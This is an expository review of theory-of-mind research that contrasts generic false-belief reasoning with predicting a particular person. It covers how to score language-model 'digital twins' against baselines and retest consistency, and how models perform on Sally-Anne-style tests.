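# Reasoning About Minds in General and Predicting One Particular Person

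## What false-belief tests ask and what predicting one person requires

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, mostly in children and usually with false-belief tests, in which participants say what a character who has missed a change will believe or do. Outside the laboratory, people face a similar-looking task when they try to predict what a particular friend, colleague or spouse thinks or will choose. Being good at false-belief tests does not necessarily make someone good at this, as the best-known test shows.

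Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the Sally-Anne test in 1985, adapting a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had used two years earlier. The test has four steps.

1. An experimenter introduces a child to two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
3. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box.
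4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.

The correct answer is the basket. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome gave this answer, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. Most children under four choose the box, where the marble really is.

A child who says "the basket" has distinguished where the marble is from where Sally believes it is, and has used her belief to predict where she will look. The prediction also depends on Sally wanting the marble, as Leslie (2000) points out; if she had lost interest in it, she would not look for it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since a child might fail because the story is difficult to follow. Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for this in 1990, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes. Sally photographs the toy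 in its original place, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the toy will be in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but the child can answer without considering what anyone thinks.

Nobody tells the child what sort of person Sally is, and the test works only if the child doesn't wonder about it. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) make this point in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* using Maxi, Wimmer and Perner's original character. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a green one. He could reasonably look in the green cupboard if he knew that his mother preferred to keep food there, or if they had agreed on it beforehand. Most people never consider this because they understand how such stories work.

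### Suspicious Sally

Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, keep every event in the Sally-Anne story and add one fact. Sally is a highly suspicious person, likely to suspect that Anne has stolen from her. Now she may well go to Anne's box first, to check. An observer who knows this about Sally and still answers "the basket" has made no mistake about false beliefs in general. The mistake is about Sally. (If she suspects the truth, indeed, her belief is no longer false, and the story has stopped being a false-belief test at all.)

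The example relies on a distinction between a mind and a mental state. Conway and colleagues use "mind" to mean a person's complete set of cognitive systems, with its more or less lasting properties, such as how suspicious, forgetful or intelligent the person is. A mental state is the content that a mind produces on some occasion. The thought "everyone in the world loves me" is a mental state, and a narcissistic mind is more likely to produce it than a modest one. An observer who can tell what kind of mind a person has should therefore have a better chance of guessing the thought.

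How might people keep track of minds? Conway and colleagues borrow an idea from research on face recognition, where psychologists have long supposed that people store each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as jaw width. In the "Mind-space" that they propose, the dimensions are ways in which minds differ, and an observer represents each acquaintance as a location. The dimensions can be correlated. If suspicious people also tend to be aggressive, then learning that Sally is suspicious shifts the observer's estimate of her aggressiveness too. Given a location, the observer estimates

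P(m | s, x),

the probability that the person is in mental state m, given the situation s and the person's position x in the observer's Mind-space.

How much the situation and the person's traits each contribute to a prediction depends on how precise a prediction each one allows. When a bear is chasing someone, the situation almost fully determines the prediction, and the person's traits add little. In another example, Owen has to predict where Anne and Walter will each look for their chocolate. The situation alone suggests that both will look in the cupboard. But Owen knows that Walter is very forgetful, so he changes his prediction for Walter but not for Anne.

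An observer can go wrong at several points in this process. Their Mind-space may lack a dimension or contain the wrong correlations. They may misplace the person within it, or place the person correctly but be mistaken about what such people think in such situations. Some observers may not bother to place anyone. When a character is anonymous, the observer has no information with which to place them, and Conway and colleagues suppose that the observer then falls back on the average of the minds they have met. In the original test, someone who has lived among untrustworthy people may therefore assume that even an anonymous Sally would suspect Anne, answer "the box", and receive the same mark as a child who does not understand false beliefs.

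Apperly and colleagues accept that people have such a model of personality, but they doubt that it helps an observer much. They think knowledge of traits is schematic, and that relying on it too heavily produces biased judgements, as stereotypes do. The objection has some force, because two people at the same point in a space of traits would receive the same prediction in any given situation, and real acquaintances know things about each other that no trait captures. Steve Jobs, for example, had a phobia of buttons, which Apperly and colleagues mention for another purpose. The phobia ruled out a number of desires he might otherwise have had, and no general dimension of personality would have revealed it. The Mind-space proposal doesn't limit the number of dimensions, so its defenders could add one for buttons, but the space would then become a list of facts about individuals.

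### Why the standard tests cannot measure knowledge of a person

A test score reflects knowledge of an individual only if the respondent has some evidence that distinguishes that individual from other people and the scorer knows what the individual actually believes. The Sally-Anne test meets neither condition. Sally has no history, so a respondent who is very good at reading particular people can do no better than one who treats everybody alike. She also has no beliefs beyond those written into the story.

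Harder tests for older children and adults have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Some use films with well-drawn characters, and a viewer might well adjust to each character's personality, but Conway and colleagues observe that the scoring doesn't take this into account. The correct interpretation is often the one that most members of a reference group chose, so the scoring rewards typical answers. Suppose a job candidate has strong technical skills but privately thinks they are weak. Raters would probably credit the candidate with confidence in those skills, and the one observer who saw the self-doubt would lose a mark.

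The tests still measure something stable that matters in life. Apperly and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 longitudinal studies in which children tended to keep their rank order on theory-of-mind tasks as they grew older (r = 0.40). Scores also correlate with social skills, even after researchers account for language ability and self-control. But the tests cannot show whether a high scorer knows anything about a given person.

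### Scoring observers against the people they watched

Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) built the Interview Task, which meets both conditions, and described it in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*. They filmed eight people in pairs in mock job interviews, with each person playing interviewer once and candidate once. Halfway through and at the end, both people privately reported what they were thinking on sliders from 0 to 100. Candidates, for instance, rated their own performance. These reports served as the answer key. The eight had also completed a short intelligence test and a personality questionnaire covering six traits (honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience).

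Sixty-one volunteers then served as observers, and Long and colleagues analysed data from 55 of them, all aged 17 to 25. Each observer watched four interviews. Before, midway through and after each one, the observer rated the traits of both people on screen and then estimated how they had answered the questions about their thoughts.

Observers' errors about a person's traits were related to their errors about that person's thoughts. For each point by which observers overrated someone on a trait, on a scale of 1 to 5, their estimates of that person's mental states rose by an average of 0.89 points out of 100 (p = 0.002). This average is very small, but the relation ran in different directions for different questions. An observer who overrates a candidate's emotionality, for example, might overestimate how nervous the candidate expects to seem and underestimate how confident the candidate is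 of getting the job, and these errors cancel in the average. Long and colleagues therefore measured how much the relation varied across combinations of trait, person and question, and found far more variation than arose by chance when they shuffled the trait labels 1,000 times. Observers' estimates of a person's thoughts also changed when they changed their minds about the person's traits as the film went on.

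In a separate questionnaire, the observers estimated how likely various traits were to occur together. Long and colleagues compared these estimates with the real correlations in a sample of 2,868 people. Observers whose estimates were closer also judged the traits of the people on film more accurately. This is what one would expect if people use general knowledge of which traits go together to infer traits they have not seen.

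Accurate judgments of a person's traits were associated with accurate judgments of that person's thoughts, but the study supports the Mind-space account less firmly than its title suggests. Observers always rated traits immediately before mental states, which may have prompted them to connect the two. The eight people they judged, seven of them women, are a small sample. The main analysis relates errors about traits to errors about mental states, so it doesn't show how much better the observers did than someone who gave the same average answer for everybody.

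Researchers also disagree about what should count as the correct answer. Long and colleagues defend self-reports because the people filmed had little reason to lie, knew that only the researchers would see their answers, and have access to their own current beliefs that nobody else has. Apperly and colleagues reply that philosophers have long contested such access, and that people may work out their own thoughts by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. They hold that good mindreading means reaching the interpretation that a group of people, including the target, would settle on after discussion. That may be a sensible standard for judging what someone "really" felt, but it suits prediction less well. If the task is to predict which answer a person will give or which option they will take, the prediction should be scored against what they actually answer or choose, even if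 introspection is unreliable or a group agrees on something else.

### Two abilities

The suspicious-Sally example and the Interview Task let us define two abilities that are often conflated as "theory of mind". Generic mental-state reasoning is working out what anyone in a described situation would believe or do. Individual modelling is predicting what one particular person believes or will choose from evidence about that person. "Machine Theory of Mind", the paper that introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict the behaviour of simulated agents, draws a similar distinction between general and agent-specific theory of mind.

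Generic reasoning can still solve a puzzle when a trait is written into the story. If test-takers are told that Sally is suspicious, they only have to work out what any suspicious person would do in her place. The story's author has already done the difficult part of modelling an individual, which is inferring from scattered behaviour that Sally is suspicious, how suspicious she is, and about what.

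Both abilities end in a claim about a belief or a choice, and both usually start from the situation. Owen starts with the generic prediction, the cupboard, and corrects it using what he knows about Walter. When the situation determines nearly everything, as with the bear, generic reasoning alone will predict a particular person very well, so a correct prediction is no evidence of knowing that person.

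The ability to solve false-belief tests and the ability to predict a particular person could each exist without the other. A respondent might solve every false-belief story, as language models now routinely solve the classic ones, yet be unable to learn from a month of someone's conduct what that person will do next. A waiter who has seen a regular customer order the same soup on forty Fridays can predict the next order from that record alone, without considering the customer's beliefs or desires. The record is no longer enough when the situation changes. If the kitchen runs out of soup, for example, some idea of what the customer wants becomes useful.

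Evidence from human observers suggests that reasoning about minds in general and predicting one particular person are at least partly separate skills in practice. Apperly and colleagues review research on "empathic accuracy", which scores observers against what the people they watch report thinking and feeling. This research has found only limited evidence that some observers are consistently better than others, and how well the two people know each other often explains performance better than the observer's ability does. However, in a study of 2,612 adolescents and adults that Apperly and colleagues also describe, young adults wrote stories from their own lives and decided which interpretations were correct. Participants did better on stories by people who resembled them, but the best performers depended least on resemblance, so some general skill at adapting to unfamiliar people probably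 exists.

Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, tested whether learning about some individuals helps people predict others. Participants saw one answer that a real American had given in an opinion survey and predicted the same person's answer to a second statement on a five-point scale. They were exactly right 44% of the time for people who shared their view on the first statement and 38% of the time for people who did not. Learning some people's true answers did not improve predictions about others. In a second experiment, participants learned which of their predictions were wrong and could revise them. Their revised answers were more accurate than random choice among the remaining options.

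These results only weakly support Payne and colleagues' conclusion that feedback improves understanding of the specific person. Participants were revising predictions on which they had just received feedback, and someone who learns that "strongly agree" is wrong can sensibly move to "slightly agree" without knowing anything more about the respondent. The failure to transfer is also weak evidence, since it followed feedback on only eight predictions. A more basic problem is that a participant who knew what most Americans say could often have been right without looking at the first answer. Payne and colleagues deliberately picked respondents who had given the most common answers, and the two statements in each pair had an average correlation of only 0.34, so the first answer accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in the second.

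## How to score predictions about one person

Anyone who knows how most people answer a question can often predict a stranger's answer. A score for individual modelling therefore has to separate knowledge of how most people answer from knowledge of the target person, the individual whose answers the predictor is trying to match. Several popular scores fail to do this, as a small example shows. Four people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

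| Person | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Item mean | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The item mean is the average of all the answers to one question. One way to predict the table is to give everybody the item means, 6, 2 and 4, which takes no information about any particular person. An "offset predictor" gets the differences between the four people exactly right but misjudges the questions. Its predictions are always one point too low on questions 1 and 3 and one point too high on question 2. It predicts 5, 3, 3 for A and D, 6, 2, 4 for B, and 4, 4, 2 for C.

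| Measure | Item means for everybody | Offset predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 0% |
| Range-scaled accuracy | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Correlation across questions, averaged over people | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Correlation across people, on each question | undefined, counted as 0 | 1.00 |
| Squared correlation of deviations | undefined, counted as 0 | 0.36 |

On the top three measures, the better score goes to the predictor that cannot tell any two people apart.

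### Scores that reward knowing the questions

Exact agreement is the share of predictions that exactly match the real answer. Using the item means as predictions gets all six of A's and D's answers right and all six of B's and C's wrong. The measure suits questions whose answers are categories, such as marital status, but on a numerical scale it treats a prediction that is slightly off the same as one that is far off.

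Range-scaled accuracy gives credit for near misses. It is

1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale).

The item means are off by one point on six of the twelve answers, so the mean absolute error is 0.5. The scale runs from 1 to 7, a range of 6, so the score is 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.92. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to score digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person to answer as that person would. A high score is less impressive than it looks, because answers drawn at random from the scale would score about 0.64 in the example and scored 0.629 on the real questions that Peng and colleagues asked.

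The correlation across questions measures, for each person, whether the predictions rise and fall with that person's answers. For the item means, it is 1.00 for A and D, 0.98 for B and 0.87 for C. It is high because everyone gives high answers to question 1 and low answers to question 2. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) computed it for 1,567 of Peng and colleagues' participants. A language model given a long description of each person reached an average correlation of 0.350, while the other participants' average answers reached 0.415.

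*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports an even wider discrepancy. Participants played five economic games for real money, deciding for example how much to give to another player. Across the five games, the predictions of a language model given only a few demographic facts about each participant had a correlation of 0.56 with what participants did. Within a single game, its predictions of which participants would give more had an average correlation of only 0.04. Some games elicit larger amounts than others, and a model can learn that without learning anything about the players.

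In 1953 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out that two sets of answers can differ in overall level, spread and pattern. A correlation reflects only the pattern, whereas errors in any of the three lower range-scaled accuracy. Neither measure separates the part of the pattern that everybody shares from the part specific to one person.

### Scores that compare people

The correlation across people measures, for each question, how well the predictions order different people by their real answers. Researchers then average it over questions. If a predictor gives everybody the same answer, the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. The offset predictor scores a perfect 1.00 although none of its twelve predictions is right, because it orders the people correctly on every question. On question 1, for example, it places B above A and D, and C below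 them.

Real predictions can behave in a similar way. On one of Peng and colleagues' questions, about feeling a lack of control, a model given only demographic facts had a correlation across people of 0.105 and a range-scaled accuracy of 0.892. Adding the participants' earlier survey answers raised the correlation to 0.555, but accuracy only to 0.907. The model became much better at identifying who felt less in control, but its predictions were hardly any closer to the numbers people chose.

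The same predictions can also score well on one correlation and poorly on the other. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins with several language models and scored them on 17 tasks. Correlations across questions were medium to large and well above what random answers produced. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could have produced.

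Even with this measure, if participants see different versions of a question, a predictor can get credit for taking into account which version each person saw, without knowing anything else about that person. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.080 for a model that had no information about the participants, and they attribute it to such differences between versions. Computing the item mean separately for each version fixes this problem.

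Ahn and colleagues use a stricter score, which they call de-meaned R². Its three-step calculation starts from the deviation, the difference between a person's answer and the item mean. B's deviations in the example are +1, −1 and +1, C's are −1, +1 and −1, and A and D have none.

1. Put all answers and predictions on a common scale from 0 to 100, if the questions use different scales.
2. Subtract each question's item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, which gives d for the answer and d̂ for the prediction.
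3. Pool every pair of person and question, compute the correlation between d and d̂, and square it.

The result, corr(d, d̂)², is the share of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions account for. It is usually small, and Ahn and colleagues give it as a percentage. When a predictor gives everybody the item mean, d̂ is always zero and the predictions account for none of the variation.

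The offset predictor orders people perfectly but scores only 0.36, because step 2 subtracts the human averages from its predictions, which does not remove its misjudgements of the questions. Subtracting its own averages instead would raise the score to 1.00. The choice matters less in practice. For one set of real predictions, Ahn and colleagues obtained 4.44% with the human averages and 5.70% with the model's own. Subtracting the human averages is better for judging predictions as they stand, and subtracting the predictor's own averages is better for judging how well it captures differences between people.

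### Baselines and the swap test

A score is hard to interpret without a simpler predictor's score on the same questions. Park and colleagues report several such baselines for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

- **Random guess.** Choosing among the options at random gave 35% exact agreement.
- **Most common answer.** Giving everyone the answer that most participants chose gave 59.3%.
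- **Demographics only.** A language model that knew each person's political ideology, party, race, gender and age reached 60.4%.

Five facts about a person, including their politics, therefore improved on the most common answer by about one percentage point.

For numerical scales the counterpart of the most common answer is the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer for everyone. The average must leave out the target person, whose own answer would otherwise help to predict itself. With only four people the difference is noticeable. If the prediction for each person is the average of the other three, range-scaled accuracy in the example falls from 0.92 to 0.89. Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting participants into five groups and predicting each group from the averages of the other four. (The item mean is not even the hardest constant to beat, since the median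 minimises absolute error.)

A predictor that is less accurate than the item mean may still be useful where no survey exists, but its accuracy is no evidence that it captures anything about individuals. This holds even though such baselines use other people's answers to the question being predicted, which a language model has usually not had access to. Some researchers leave the baselines out for that reason, and nobody can compute an item mean for a question that nobody has answered. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 edition of the survey instead of their own sample, exact agreement on the 132 questions available was 56.3%.

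Researchers can also run the same language model without any description of the person. Peng and colleagues got a range-scaled accuracy of 0.734 this way. This comparison is fair in a different way because only the personal information changes.

The swap test is a more direct check of whether personal information mattered. Researchers score the predictions made for one person against another person's answers. If the predictor gives everyone the item means, a swap changes nothing. Swapping the offset predictor's forecasts for B and C lowers its accuracy from 0.83 to 0.75. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned a language model's predictions 10,000 times among participants in the same studies. The squared correlation of deviations fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the model was using the persona, the description of the person it was given. The test establishes that personal information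 had some effect, but 4.44% is still a small share of the variance. Swapping only between people with the same demographics would be a harder test, because knowledge of the group would no longer help.

### Retest consistency

Retest consistency is how closely people reproduce their own answers when asked the same questions again later. It gives a sense of how well anyone could predict them. Park and colleagues' participants gave exactly the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

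Retest consistency depends partly on the interval between interviews, since people may remember their answers after a short one or change their minds over a long one. Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings had estimated the reliability of many of the same survey questions from interviews two years apart, using a method that separates real change from error. On 108 of 131 shared questions, the two-week consistency that Park and colleagues measured was higher than those estimates. Park and colleagues suspect that some participants remembered their first answers, which would make the retest a demanding standard. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because both of a person's answers contain some chance variation. A prediction based on the person's settled opinion could match the first answer more closely than the second answer does.

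Many studies divide a predictor's accuracy by retest consistency, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. Park and colleagues' best simulation, which used a long interview and survey answers, had 72.8% exact agreement. Dividing that by the retest consistency of 79.5% gives 0.92. The 85% reported for an earlier version of their simulations is also a ratio of this kind. A ratio of 0.92 can make the simulation seem closer to the real person than it is, because the ratio measures from zero and even a random guess scores 0.44. Always choosing the most common answer scores 0.75, and using demographics alone scores 0.76.

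It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between a baseline and the retest a predictor closes:

(predictor − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline).

A score of 0 means the predictor does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it does as well as the person's own repeated answers. With a demographics-only baseline, the best simulation closes (72.8 − 60.4) ÷ (79.5 − 60.4), or 65%, of the gap, which is substantial but more modest than 0.92.

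The two calculations can lead to opposite conclusions. In data from another survey of about 2,000 Americans, Ahn and colleagues scored digital twins at 72.65 out of 100, against 81.63 for people's own retest, a ratio of 89.0%. The item-mean baseline, which predicts the same average answer for everyone, scored 75.56, a ratio of 92.6%. Because the twins scored below the baseline, they closed minus 48% of the gap between it and the retest. However, when the baseline is already close to the retest, a trivial difference in accuracy becomes a large percentage of the gap, so this percentage is best read next to the raw scores.

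### Leakage

Researchers test a predictor by hiding a person's answer to one question, called the held-out question, and comparing the prediction with that answer. Leakage occurs when the hidden answer still reaches the predictor in some other way.

The persona may already contain the answer to a test question. Park and colleagues asked participants in a survey whether their mother had held a paid job for a year or more during their childhood, but the interviewer had already asked them almost the same thing. The team compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand, and removed 27 survey questions from the test. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based simulations by 2.9 percentage points.

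The boundary between a leak and legitimate evidence is not sharp. A language model checked 200 of the cleaned transcripts and classified about 10% of a person's remaining questions as answered outright in the interview, and 41% as either answered or implied. One participant mentioned having been on disability for 17 years, which implies that the participant has no supervisor. Drawing such conclusions is part of modelling an individual. Survey-based personas are a harder case. Simulations predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong were given the same person's answer about sex between young teenagers. A correct prediction here reflects real knowledge of the person, but it is weak evidence of how well the predictor would do on an unfamiliar topic. A stricter design withholds the whole group of related questions, as Park and colleagues did for personality traits.

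Answers can also leak through training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of published psychology, and may reproduce a famous result because it was in that data. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one. This kind of leak mostly reveals how people behave on average, so it inflates results on reproducing experiments more than results on predicting individuals.

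Further training on human answers can affect individual scores too. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that others had trained on answers from 170 social science experiments. Its squared correlation of deviations was 7.57% on those experiments but 0.73% on 40 experiments left out of the training. A model without this training scored 1.50% on the first set and 1.77% on the second, so the drop was not simply because the 40 were harder. Researchers may miss this problem if they hold out single answers from studies the model has already seen, rather than whole studies.

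### Matching a population and matching its members

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. Predictions may match the average answer to each question, the spread and shape of the answers, and each person's deviation from the average. A pollster who wants a country's average opinion needs only the first and doesn't have to know who holds which opinion. Peng and colleagues measure the first level by the difference between the twins' and humans' averages, in human standard deviations, and the second by the ratio of the two spreads.

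Success at the first two levels is no guarantee of the third. Suppose a predictor has everyone's answers right except that it gives B's to C and C's to B. For each question the average and the spread are perfect, and a pollster would have no complaint. The correlation across people is −1.00. (The squared correlation of deviations is 1.00, so anyone using that measure should check the sign before squaring.)

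Predicting individuals accurately can conflict with matching the distribution of answers in a population. If the evidence suggests only that B leans somewhat above average, the best single guess for B is a little above average, even if B's real answer turns out to be extreme. Good predictions about individuals therefore vary less than the individuals do. Adding random variation would make a set of predictions look more like a real population but make the individual predictions worse. Zhang and Ma found a similar effect. When they adjusted their digital twins' answers, partly at random, to follow the human distribution, correlations across people fell for every model they tried.

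Most published evidence concerns populations. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. By their criteria, 35 of the papers checked only average answers and 11 checked the distribution of answers. The remaining six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none reported how accurately the item mean, the average answer to each question, would have predicted those answers.

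## Language models on false-belief tests

Developers train language models to predict how a text continues, so false-belief tests are easy to adapt. A researcher writes a story, stops partway through a sentence about what a character believes or where she will look, and sees which word the model supplies. In February 2023, two papers used this method and reached opposite conclusions.

### Forty new stories

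Sally-Anne stories are common online, so a model could give the right answer from memory. For this reason, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Half followed the Sally-Anne pattern of a moved object, and the rest were "unexpected contents" tasks. In one of the latter, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside.

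The model then completes two sentences. In one, the missing word is what Sam sees when she opens the bag, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the other, it is what she tells a friend on the phone that the bag she found is full of, which tests what the model predicts about her belief. OpenAI's GPT-4 completed each sentence 1,000 times and always wrote "popcorn" for what Sam sees and "chocolate" for what she tells her friend.

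A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would also get this right. To guard against that, Kosinski added three control versions of each story, in which the character believes the truth. Sam might look in the bag before reading the label, the label might be correct, or a cousin might tell her what the bag contains. He also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions. That makes eight stories with two sentences each to complete, and a model solved a task only if it completed all 16 correctly.

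GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about unexpected contents and 60% of those about moved objects. Two slightly older models, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, solved 20%, and the smallest and oldest models solved none. Six-year-olds also solve about 75%, according to a meta-analysis of 178 studies, though researchers usually score children less strictly.

GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and 20% once it also had to pass the controls. Much of its early success therefore didn't depend on working out what the character knew. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski suggests that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, since so much writing describes people with differing beliefs. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang,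 Pang and colleagues welcomed the controls but asked for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning.

### Small changes to the story

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered details in two stories from the first version of Kosinski's paper in ways that should change the answer. He tested GPT-3.5, the best model in that version, which had passed both original stories. In one story, John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

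| Change to the story | Reasonable answer | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate on the label's account | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | The new container | The old container, 94% |
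| The question is what Mark thinks, who moved the cat | The box | The basket, 99% |

The errors depended on the wording. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly rated "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate" when completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. Ullman first reported an error on this sentence too, but later traced it to a stray double space in the prompt.

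Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the procedure. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma that we must either credit the models with theory of mind or give up the tests. A test can be valid for people and still be poor evidence about a machine, which may reach the answer in another way.

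Kosinski replied that a few failures on two of forty tasks do not show how often a model fails. This is true, but Ullman's argument is about which procedure the model uses, and a few well-chosen failures can be evidence of that. Kosinski's stronger reply is that a model that fails the transparent-bag story may lack an understanding of transparency rather than of belief.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), reviewing the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that spelling out this inference removed many of the errors. But transparency can't explain why GPT-3.5 was wrong about Mark, or about a label that Sam had written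 herself.

### Models and adults on the same tests

Ullman's argument depends on people finding his changes trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did poorly too. Both people and models may follow the familiar script or overlook what a glass box implies, and Strachan and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

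The main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with adults on five kinds of test, using about 50 adults and 15 separate sessions of each model per test. The adults and all three models scored close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 also matched or beat the adults at understanding hints, irony and stories about misdirection.

GPT-4 did worse on faux pas tests, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and calls them horrible. The correct answer to whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new is no, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually replied that the story didn't say. Only two of 349 responses were that she knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. LLaMA2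 did better than the human adults on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to call characters ignorant whatever the story said.

GPT-4's caution was reasonable in one respect, since the text leaves the matter open. Someone who knew Lisa to be spiteful might well answer yes. As with the film-based tests for adults, answers earn credit for matching the usual interpretation of a character nobody knows anything else about.

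### Results from 2025 and 2026

Current models have little trouble with the classic stories, so newer tests use unfamiliar ones or require something other than an answer about a character. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates random stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on a Sally-Anne story with five events, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on a set of the program's stories. In a 100-event version, the question is where one character thinks a second character thinks a third one is. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, released about two years apart, differed by only nine percentage points on it. Models did better when asked where people had actually gone, so at least part of the difficulty lay in tracking beliefs.

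How much of this ability could come from patterns in language alone? Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying whether a character saw an object being moved, whether the last sentence said that he "thinks" it is somewhere or "looks" for it there, and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. For each version they computed

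log P(original place) − log P(new place),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each place as the next word. The result should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, what the character had seen reliably shifted this number in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, not far above chance, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one story. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size. The models' probabilities did not fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks". Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could explain the effect of the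 verb but only part of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. This conclusion applies to the models they sampled, which were small and mostly from older families. Larger models did better, so the study doesn't rule out that a much larger one would close the gap.

A model may also give the correct final answer but make mistakes about the rest of the story. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball while Bob is away, and a model correctly says that Bob will look in the old place. It then wrongly says that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the new place, even though Bob doesn't know she moved it. *OmniToM* therefore asked models to list everyone's relevant beliefs in 895 stories and to label each belief, for example as true or false and as private or shared. The stories came from *ToMBench* (2024), a broader collection of tests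 on which GPT-4 had scored about ten percentage points below people, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

The best labelling accuracy was 85.95%. Models found it harder to list the beliefs, and the best F1 score was 61.63%. F1 falls both when a model misses beliefs and when it lists ones that aren't there. Models had particular trouble identifying which facts each character knew. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced most of the answer key. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it by comparing candidates with human annotations of 21 stories. Some apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between models.

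In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced the story with a coordination game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. They need a Schelling point, an option that each player expects the other to find obvious. If one player is a baker, the other is a carpenter, and the words are "bread", "hammer", "measure" and "house", the best choice depends on what each player knows.

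- **Both know both professions.** They should choose "measure", which has something to do with each of them.
- **Only the baker knows the other's profession.** The carpenter has no reason to think of bread, so both should choose "hammer".
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** They should choose "house", a common word unconnected with either job.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20 to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. The usual mistake in this situation was choosing a word associated with one's own profession, as if the partner could see that profession.

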